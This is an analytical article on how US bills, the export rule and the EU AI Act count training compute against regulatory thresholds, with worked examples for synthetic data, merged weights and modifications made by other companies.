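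The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one could have mattered more over time. It applied to any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. If that took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would need no licence. Each stronger open release could have raised this threshold for everybody. Nothing in the exemption would have lowered it, even when training methods improved, so that companies would have certainty.

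Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Removing the rule from the regulations requires a notice in the Federal Register, which the department said would follow. The announcement left 4E091 in the regulations but unenforced, and its formal status since then depends on whether that notice has been published.

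### The FRONTIER Act: California's sentence with one word changed

The main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, returned to a short formula. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to committee on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and pay for yearly audits. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, already had a threshold of 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

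The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The corresponding phrase in SB 53 is "other material modifications." Whether compute for synthetic data, discarded runs and the teacher model's training counts is as uncertain as it is in California. The bill does not reuse the 10 percent test.

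The change from "material" to "substantial" may be an accident, but it makes the counting sentence worse. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights involves no training. The definition also applies only to frontier models, but the counting sentence is meant to establish whether a model is one. A method that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, such as merging two models, might fall outside the count, although SB 53's undefined phrase could cover it. The simplest fix would be to restore California's "material".

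The FRONTIER Act is also less clear than SB 53 about companies that build on each other's models. SB 53 requires that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount. The bill refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. This probably means the entity's own computing, for the same reason as in SB 53, but a regulator could argue more easily than in California that an earlier company's pretraining counts too.

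Most of the heavier duties depend on a second, financial test. A large frontier developer must, together with its affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. That spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and would naturally include failed runs and teacher models that the compute count may leave out. The test matters only if the company has a frontier model by the compute count.

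### Who could change the count

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would give the Under Secretary no express power to decide which operations count. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years. One of the factors to consider is progress in algorithms, which is strange when the threshold can only be raised. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it.

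The bill might unintentionally give the Under Secretary some power over how training compute is counted. Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to set criteria for what makes a modification "substantial". The sentence on counting uses the same term, so those criteria could affect which later changes to a model count toward its compute total.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which might presumably specify how to count operations as well as the threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

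By December 2026, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by who would test models and who could block them. It does not discuss which operations each bill would count toward training compute, but the powers it describes show how much could depend on that count.

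Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the bill relies on a compute threshold to identify such models, a dispute over synthetic data could determine whether a company may release a model. The developer would need an answer before release, and preferably before training, when it can still change its plans, so a short formula like California's would serve it poorly.

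The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would leave more to a regulator. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input. To limit it, the Center would have to decide what to count, however the bill identified the models it covered. The count would probably have to include more than the compute used for one finished model, because a limit that left out experiments and failed runs would do little to slow a company down. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which would leave time to write such a rule.

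The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would instead limit the Commerce Department's discretion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to it. Anthropic has separately called for a threshold of 10^25 operations. If its bill used any compute threshold and gave the department as little say over definitions as over standards, judges would have to decide case by case what compute counts. They might reach inconsistent answers, since even the export rule's 25 percent test, which specialists wrote, leaves room for two answers about the same model.

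## The EU AI Act: which computation enters a model's total

Unlike California and the US federal government, the European Union has both a compute threshold in force and an official list of which computation counts toward the total.

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such abilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

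The word "cumulative" rules out counting pretraining alone, but the article doesn't define the term. Recital 111 partly defines it. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but aren't binding by themselves. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Unlike California's law, the recital explicitly mentions synthetic data, but it doesn't mention discarded data, failed experiments or the training of other models.

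Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on safety measures it has added. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider whose model is barely above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A counting error is therefore easier to correct than in California, where the total alone determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model. But the count still determines which providers have to notify the Commission and who has the burden of proof.

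### Two totals for the same model

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. A provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative threshold is 10^23 operations for models that generate language, or images or video from text. To decide whether the model has systemic risk, the provider counts cumulative compute, which is broader.

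The Commission doesn't explain the difference, but it wants the first test to be simple because many small companies must apply it. A company can usually estimate the narrower total from the number of parameters and tokens, without tracing where its data came from. For a small model, this total can leave out most of the computation involved. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion synthetic tokens takes 9 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold. If a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generated those tokens, that took another 10^24 operations, eleven times as much, and none of them count. The Commission can still treat the smaller model as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

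### What the cumulative total includes

The European Commission tells providers calculating cumulative compute to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or the updates in reinforcement learning. It also includes compute for training meant only to make the model safer, although the recital refers to work intended to improve capabilities.

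Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks. Erben, Negele and colleagues advise against such exemptions in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), because safety training is hard to separate from other training and can itself make a model more capable. Their position is more practical, since a developer could describe much of its fine-tuning as safety work. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. One of them, Lennart Heim, had a year earlier recommended counting only pretraining.

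When a model trains on synthetic data that is not public, the provider must count the forward passes used to generate the data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest. For synthetic data, the EU rule counts only the compute used to generate the data, and it sets no minimum, unlike the US export rule with its 10 percent test.

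The wording leaves some doubt about calls in which a teacher model plans, checks or grades practice problems, as in the *RODS* project, because a provider could argue that these were not passes "used to generate the data". The Commission's reasoning would include both the grading and the rejected problems, since the kept problems depended on both. Compute used to produce weights that a developer merges or reuses also counts.

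If all the training and data generation for the hypothetical student model is reduced to a tenth, its total compute is close to the EU threshold. The developer pretrains the model on 5 trillion tokens. The teacher privately generates one trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 100 billion.

| Work | Operations | In the narrow total? | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
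| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 2.5 × 10^24 | Probably not | Yes, under the general rule |
| Synthetic data the developer kept | 0.1 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Synthetic data it threw away | 0.9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 12.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **7.0 × 10^24** | **1.05 × 10^25** |

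The Act presumes that this model has systemic risk, but only by 5 percent. Several of the exclusions could bring it back under.

### What stays out, and whether the reasons hold

The Commission presents its exclusions as examples that may change as technology evolves. It excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This reason is sound for text collected from the web, where nobody can tell how much of it came from a model, or which model. For such text, the exclusion also fits the recital, because whoever generated the text was not trying to improve the model later trained on it.

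Neither argument justifies excluding data that a developer generates for its own model and then publishes, because the developer knows which text it generated and can estimate the compute. The exclusion still covers this data. The student's developer could lower the model's total to 9.5 × 10^24 by publishing the 100 billion tokens it kept. The discarded tokens would apparently be excluded as well, because the Commission counts them only if the model trains on non-public data. The annex doesn't specify whether publication must come before training or how long the data must stay available. Using this loophole has a disadvantage for the developer, because competitors could use the published data, and outsiders could at least inspect it. Limiting the exclusion to data that somebody else generated would close the loophole.

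Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) doesn't count if they are "purely diagnostic". Testing a model doesn't change its weights, and counting the tests would give a developer near the threshold a reason to do fewer of them. If the developer then trains the model to resist attacks that another model generated during red-teaming, those attacks become training data, and the compute used to generate them should count. Compute is harder to classify when a developer trains ten versions from one checkpoint, tests them all and releases the best. The nine rejected versions are as necessary to the choice as the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, but Erben and colleagues would leave out such versions and count only the final training run.

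They reason that experiments advance the field generally instead of belonging to one model. The Commission's exclusion for exploratory research is similar, but it covers only compute that helps "through lessons learnt by humans". The words "by humans" could matter, because a developer may have a program try hundreds of settings on small models and pass the best ones straight to the large run. No human needs to learn anything from this, so under a literal reading the search counts, as would experiments that an AI agent ran and acted on by itself. A better test would be whether any weights or data from the experiment went into the final model. Compute that produced only knowledge would then be excluded, whether a person or a program acquired that knowledge.

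The Commission also excludes experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results the developer discards. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples. Suppose the teacher generated its trillion tokens in ten rounds, and the developer trained only on the last. If the first nine were failed experiments, the student's total is 9.6 × 10^24. If the ten rounds were one batch from which the developer picked the best tenth, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, even though the teacher used the same amount of compute. A workable test would be whether the developer chose the last round by comparing it with the others, since the others were then part of the selection. Applying that test requires records from the time, because the developer later has a strong incentive to describe the first nine rounds as failures.

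The European Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models but gives no reason. Its examples are reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning, and value functions, which estimate how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Erben and colleagues point out that even with complete records, nobody could work out how much of an auxiliary model's training contributed to the main model's abilities. That is a fair objection to counting the whole training of a large model that scores answers for many others, but it is weaker for a reward model that a developer uses to train one model and never uses again. All of that compute went towards one model, and the Commission's general rule would otherwise count it. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models when two models improve each other during training.

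The exclusion covers only the training of a reward model, so the compute used to run it when scoring attempts should count. Likewise, for distillation, the list excludes only the training of the teacher model.

The case for exclusion is clearest for recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, and the backward pass needs them. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers delete some and calculate them again later. Recomputing them doesn't change the finished model. If it counted, two developers could train identical models and get different totals because one had less memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third. The parameter formula leaves out this repeated work, but a record of all the arithmetic the chips completed would include it.

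### Measuring to within 30 percent

Providers may use the hardware formula, the parameter formula or any other method, but the result must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8.0 × 10^24 operations, the true total can therefore be anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, so it may exceed the 10^25 threshold. The true total may exceed the threshold whenever the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. The student's developer could report 8.1 × 10^24 and still be within the margin.

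The margin of error doesn't change Article 51(2), which refers to the computation used, not an estimate of it. A provider that later discovered a true total above 10^25 would have to notify the Commission. But the guidelines tell providers to compare their estimate with the threshold, and they don't require notification when the estimate is below the threshold but the true total could be above it. Requiring it would in effect lower the threshold to 7.7 × 10^24 for anyone who could not measure more precisely. That seems a reasonable burden, since a provider could avoid it by keeping better records.

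The choice of method can matter more than the exclusions. Erben and colleagues compared hardware and parameter estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For example, one method might give 8.0 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 9.5 × 10^24 in this example. The regulator could also use a large gap between the estimates to spot a mistake or omission. The Commission didn't adopt the recommendation, so a provider can submit a single figure.

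Part of the difference comes from simplifications in the parameter formula, though their effect can be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a calculation that includes the extra work on long texts. The hardware formula doesn't distinguish between the tasks the chips performed. If the same chips train a model, evaluate it and run failed experiments, the provider has to separate the excluded work by some other means.

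Neither method works well when the teacher belongs to another company. A developer that buys text through an online service knows how many tokens it received, but usually not the teacher's active parameters or how many samples the seller discarded. The 30 percent margin helps because it applies to the whole total. In the student's case, the developer could underestimate the compute used to generate the synthetic data by half, and the total would be off by only about 5 percent.

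The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Using half as many bits per number typically doubles a chip's speed, but Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. A discount for low precision would therefore let developers train more capable models under the same threshold. A provider using the hardware formula must take the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training and measure utilisation against that same speed. The April 2025 draft explicitly required an average when training mixed formats. The final text mentions averaging only across different types of chip, which makes it easier to use the slower 16-bit speed for 8-bit training and record half the true total.

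Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations, whereas the American definitions include integer ones. A developer that trained a model partly with integer operations could argue that those operations don't count. The Commission's instruction to count "all operations" suggests that they do, but its guidelines can't widen the article.

### Notifying the Commission before training ends

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run starts. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total.

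The student model's developer plans from the outset to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations, so it would have to notify the Commission before training began. If it had planned only 2.0 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, its estimate would have been 9.0 × 10^24 and it would not have had to notify. If it then decided during training to extend reinforcement learning to 3.5 × 10^24 operations, the two-week notification period would start when it made that decision.

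An early notification gives the Commission time to prepare but little information to assess. Erben and colleagues suggested adding a more detailed report after training and another when the model is final. These later reports could replace the planned compute total with a measured one.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) contained a shorter counting rule, which the Commission revised considerably in three months.

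| Question | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What is the general test? | Part of the training or "directly feeding into" it | Contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Does work before the large pretraining run count? | No | Yes, if it contributed and no exclusion applies |
| Does public synthetic data count? | No exclusion for it | No |
| Does training reward models or teachers count? | Not addressed | No |
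| How much error is acceptable? | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% overall |
| What must a provider estimate before pretraining? | Pretraining compute | Cumulative compute |

The draft's cut-off at the start of pretraining contradicted its rule on synthetic data. Developers have to generate synthetic pretraining data before they can train on it, so the cut-off would have excluded much of the generation that the rule required them to count. The July test avoids this problem because it depends on what the work contributed instead of when it happened. But the draft clearly excluded small test runs and the tuning of training settings, while under the final text, whether they count depends on the phrase about human lessons.

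The change to early estimates reflects how training had developed. In April, the Commission still described pretraining as the "vast majority" of training compute, but it makes up only 57 percent of the student model's total. Under the draft, the student's developer would have estimated 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP before pretraining and would not have had to notify the Commission until later.

Industry objected most to counting synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response in the German parliament's lobbying register to the draft guidelines, called it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic parts of a data set. That objection is fair for data that a company buys, but a company that runs its own teacher model can record the chip time, as the *RODS* researchers did. The response added that a developer rarely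 trains on everything it generates. The Commission's example addresses this point by counting all 100 samples generated.

Erben and colleagues raise a more principled objection. They would count the compute used to generate data only if the data depended on the current state of the model in training. Ordinary synthetic text wouldn't qualify because, like text written by people, it can be reused for any number of models. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111. Their argument from reuse would also exclude the compute used to train a pretrained checkpoint, since a developer can build many models from one checkpoint, yet nobody suggests leaving that compute out of those models' totals.

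In its response, industry also complained that no standard method existed for measuring training compute, and asked the Commission to accept robust estimates. The final guidelines largely do so by allowing any method accurate to within the 30 percent margin.

### The rule in 2026

The Commission has not replaced its guidelines of 18 July 2025, which are still the version on its download page, European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, added a list of questions and answers in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the list covers how the classification of systemic risk relates to compute thresholds. The Commission had not yet requested a formal technical standard for general-purpose models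 by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

The threshold has not changed either. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. He also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act, did not change the threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 with reviews twice a year, and the industry response also called for 10^26.

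A higher threshold would exempt the small student, but the same questions about published data and failed experiments would then arise for the full-sized version, at 1.05 × 10^26. To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a legally binding measure that Parliament and the member states can block, but it can change the list of exclusions by revising its guidelines. That makes it easy to close a loophole but gives providers less certainty, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "cumulative" means. The court might decide, for example, that a developer's own published data counts after all.

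Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers in such a case up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to CADE, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Because the Commission must protect the trade secrets it learns in these cases, it could agree with one company on what counts as a failed experiment, and that company's competitors might never find out.

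## The EU AI Act: new versions, merged weights and changes by other companies

To add up the compute behind a model, a provider has to know where the model begins and ends, which the AI Act doesn't specify. Because developers keep training their models after release, branch off new versions and combine old ones, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines define a model broadly. A model begins with its large pretraining run, which builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the same provider later does to it, or has another company do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release.

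### A new name for the same model

Suppose the provider of the full-size hypothetical student model, which took 1.05 × 10^26 operations, trains the finished checkpoint for another 2.0 × 10^25 operations on programming tasks and sells the result under a new name. The result still counts as the same model, and its total is now 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The provider has to update the documentation and keep assessing the risks, but it doesn't have to prepare a separate set of documents.

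Under the April draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the provider would have had two models. The draft presumed that a provider's later training created a distinct model with systemic risk if that training used more than a third of the 10^25 threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. The final rule is simpler, and a provider can't restart the count by renaming the model. If a model took 9.0 × 10^24 operations to train and its provider adds another 2.0 × 10^24 one year after release, the total passes 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission.

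The broad boundary can also postpone a provider's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. If the student model came out in June 2025, its provider would also have until August 2027 to make a programming version released in December 2026 comply. A competitor that pretrained a similar model from scratch in 2026 would have to comply from the day of release. The extra time makes sense for data that a company collected before the rules applied, but not for 2.0 × 10^25 operations of new training.

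A provider may therefore prefer to describe a new run as further training of an old model, and the guidelines give no figure for distinguishing that from training a new one. With 2.0 × 10^25 operations, the developer could train the student on almost 17 trillion more tokens, a third as many as in its original pretraining. If those tokens were general text instead of programming tasks, the run might count as a second large pretraining run, which would start a new model.

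It's also unclear how to count two versions that branch off from one checkpoint. Suppose a provider uses 7.0 × 10^24 operations to pretrain a small model, then makes a chat version and a coding version with another 2.0 × 10^24 each. Each version took 9.0 × 10^24 operations. But if both count as the same model, the total could be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting each branch separately fits the purpose of the threshold better, because the chat training didn't add to the coding version's abilities.

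### Merged and reused weights

When a developer builds a new model from existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train those weights. This applies whether the developer averages the weights of two models or starts a new training run from an old model's weights instead of from random numbers. It follows from the Commission's general rule that all compute that contributed to a model's abilities counts.

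The rule matters most for merging. If a developer merges two models that each took 6.0 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. Without the rule, the developer could report a total close to zero.

A full count can overstate what the earlier training contributed. A merged model may be hardly better than either of its parts, and a long new run may overwrite most of what the old weights contained. But compute records don't measure how much of a run's effect survives, so any discount would be a guess. If merging improved a model little, its provider can still contest the presumption.

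The guidelines don't specify how to count compute when the merged models share a checkpoint. Suppose both came from a checkpoint that took 6.0 × 10^24 operations to train, and each was then trained separately for another 1.5 × 10^24. Adding their totals gives 1.5 × 10^25, but this counts the shared pretraining twice. The better figure is 9.0 × 10^24, the number of operations the developer performed.

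The Commission counts none of the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 training operations toward the student's total, because the student trained only on text the teacher generated. It would have counted all of them if the student's developer had started from the teacher's weights.

### When another company becomes the provider

The rule on reused weights applies no matter who trained them. If a company briefly fine-tunes another company's large model, the new model's total therefore includes the compute used to train the original. To keep such companies from taking on a large developer's duties, the European Commission uses a separate test. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the student model, the limit is 3.5 × 10^25. The US export rule had a similar test, set at 25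 percent.

The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission decides case by case who made a modification. One important factor is who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the change may therefore count as the original provider's.

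Rebranding another company's model is more contentious. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that does so should become the model's provider even if it trains nothing, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* an IT company that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own name. The company had changed only the instructions and the documents the chatbots could consult, and concluded that it wasn't a model provider. The guidelines support that conclusion, since a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant.

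The one-third test requires the original model's total training compute, which its provider may keep secret. If the modifier doesn't know the total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit: a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't. These limits are almost always lower than a third of the model's actual total. A company that adds 2.0 × 10^25 operations to the student model is well below a third if it knows the student's total, but at six times the fixed limit if it doesn't. Its duties then depend on how much the original provider chooses to disclose. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for the two companies to divide responsibility by contract, and a clause requiring the original provider to disclose its total would be an obvious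 addition.

The choice of limit can matter a lot, as it does for the Thomson model, which Chen and colleagues trained from one of Alibaba's models. Their further training took 4.6 × 10^23 operations, which is more than a third of the original model's total if that total was below about 1.4 × 10^24. If they could not estimate the original total, their training would be far below the fixed limit for a model with systemic risk, but about 14 times the fixed limit for other models.

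### Why the limit is a fraction

The April draft set fixed limits of roughly 3 × 10^21 operations for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. The European Commission replaced them with a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^23 for one with 200 billion. A fixed limit might make only the company with the larger model a provider, although both trained on the same data.

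This reasoning supports adjusting the limit for the number of parameters, but the Commission's fraction also adjusts it for the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's size unchanged, so the parameters cancel out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

For ordinary training, the test is therefore whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, regardless of the model's size. The Commission's annex includes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A modifier can train the first on up to 12 trillion more tokens without becoming a provider, but the second on only 4 trillion.

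The fraction also allows very large modifications of the largest models. A company can add 3.4 × 10^25 operations to the student model without becoming a provider, though the Act presumes systemic risk when a model trained from scratch exceeds 10^25 operations, less than a third of that amount.

### Two companies in a row

Suppose company A provides the student model. Company B trains it with a further 3.0 × 10^25 operations and releases its version, and company C trains that version with another 3.0 × 10^25. The last row of the table shows the result if one company does all the added training.

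| Who trains | Operations added | Total afterwards | Provider if A's total is known? | Provider if A's total is unknown? | Provider under the April draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.35 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, after B | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.65 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B alone | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.65 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

C's model took 57 percent more compute in total to train than A's, but neither B nor C is its provider. A's duties cover only the changes that A makes or commissions. If A had done the same training itself, it would have had to assess the resulting model's risks.

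It is unclear whether the "original" model for C is A's model or B's version. C's limit is 3.5 × 10^25 under the first reading and 4.5 × 10^25 under the second. Under the second reading, each company in a chain could add a third of the running total, which could reach almost 2.4 times A's compute after three companies. The first reading is better because B's changes were too small to make B the provider of a new model.

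Splitting the work can also keep a model from ever having a provider with systemic-risk duties. Suppose A's model took 9.0 × 10^24 operations, all of them spent directly on updating its weights, and B adds 2.0 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but neither company has the duties, because A's own model is below the threshold and B added less than a third of A's total. Under the AI Office's draft guidelines, B would have had the duties if the sum passed 10^25 and B knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, A's total. Hacker and Holweg approved of this condition because it stopped companies from avoiding the rules by dividing up development, but the final guidelines omit it.

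Restoring that condition would close the gap for models near the threshold. For longer chains, the Commission could compare A's total with all the compute added since A's version, rather than with each company's share. C would then be responsible for a change of 6.0 × 10^25, well over the limit. To calculate this, C would need B's figure, which B currently has no duty to pass on.

### Compute or behaviour

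The European Commission defends the one-third limit partly by saying that such cases are rare. It expects few modifications to reach the limit at present, and describes the test as preparation for a time when companies use more compute to modify models. The limit is high. All of the student's reinforcement learning took 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and a company that repeated it on the finished model would only just reach a third. But few companies will pass a high limit even if many make important changes, so the small number of cases doesn't show that the limit is in the right place.

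The Commission also calls the one-third test only an indicative criterion. The underlying rule is that a modifier becomes a provider when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still decide that C is a provider. However, the Commission's question-and-answer page states the test much more firmly. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that stayed below a third could reasonably cite that page if the Commission tried to fine it.

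Critics object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, point out that changes that take little compute can have large effects, and that those who modify models may struggle to estimate the figures. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes another provider's powerful model on hate speech. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but it takes so little compute that the company is far below the limit.

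Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add a structured check for major new risks, called consequence scanning. Failing either would normally make the modifier a provider. They rejected a stricter rule, under which every modification would count as substantial until testing showed otherwise, because small companies might be unable to do the testing. Their compromise would cover the hate-speech model, but it relies on the modifier to look for risks honestly and to judge which ones are major. It also covers changes other than training, so a company that connected a model to documents from a nuclear regulator might become a provider without changing any weights.

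Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They wrote it for the same Joint Research Centre collection as Erben and colleagues' study. Unlike Hacker and Holweg, they don't treat new instructions or access to documents as changes to the model, because these change only its input. They also start from the case of a provider that builds a new version of its own model. Under the guidelines, such a version can never count as a new model.

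Their preferred method is to test both models and give each a score in four broad areas of ability. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

A modified model could count as new if its distance from the original, measured as the sum of the changes in its abilities, exceeds a limit set by the regulator. One reason for using this sum is that successive changes add up, as long as they don't reverse each other. If company B improves one ability of company A's model by 2 points, and company C then improves another ability of B's version by 2, C's model is 4 points from A's. With a limit of 3 points, a regulator would find a new model by comparing C's version with A's, but not by comparing each version with the one before. A behavioural test therefore also requires a decision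 about which model is the original.

The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of 0.55, the similarity is 0.67, where 1 means that the models always make the same choice with full confidence. The two methods can disagree. For example, if a modified model does much better on the hardest questions but answers the rest as before, its similarity stays high although its ability has risen. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models do many things, while CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions.

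But ability scores could miss the critics' main example, a model fine-tuned on hate speech. Such a model may reason as well as before but be more inclined to produce abuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's inclinations, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring inclinations to future work. Comparing answers to questions about harmful requests would be more useful here than their preferred method.

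The study contains no experiments and sets no limit, so it doesn't show whether a third of the original compute is too much or too little. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that compute could be used to predict changes in behaviour, but only after testing. They propose modifying several models with one technique at a time, varying the amount of compute or data, and measuring how much the ability scores change. If compute predicts these changes well, a regulator can translate a limit on changes in behaviour into a limit on compute. They expect the relationship to differ between techniques, because some fine-tuning methods achieve the same change with less compute, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one.

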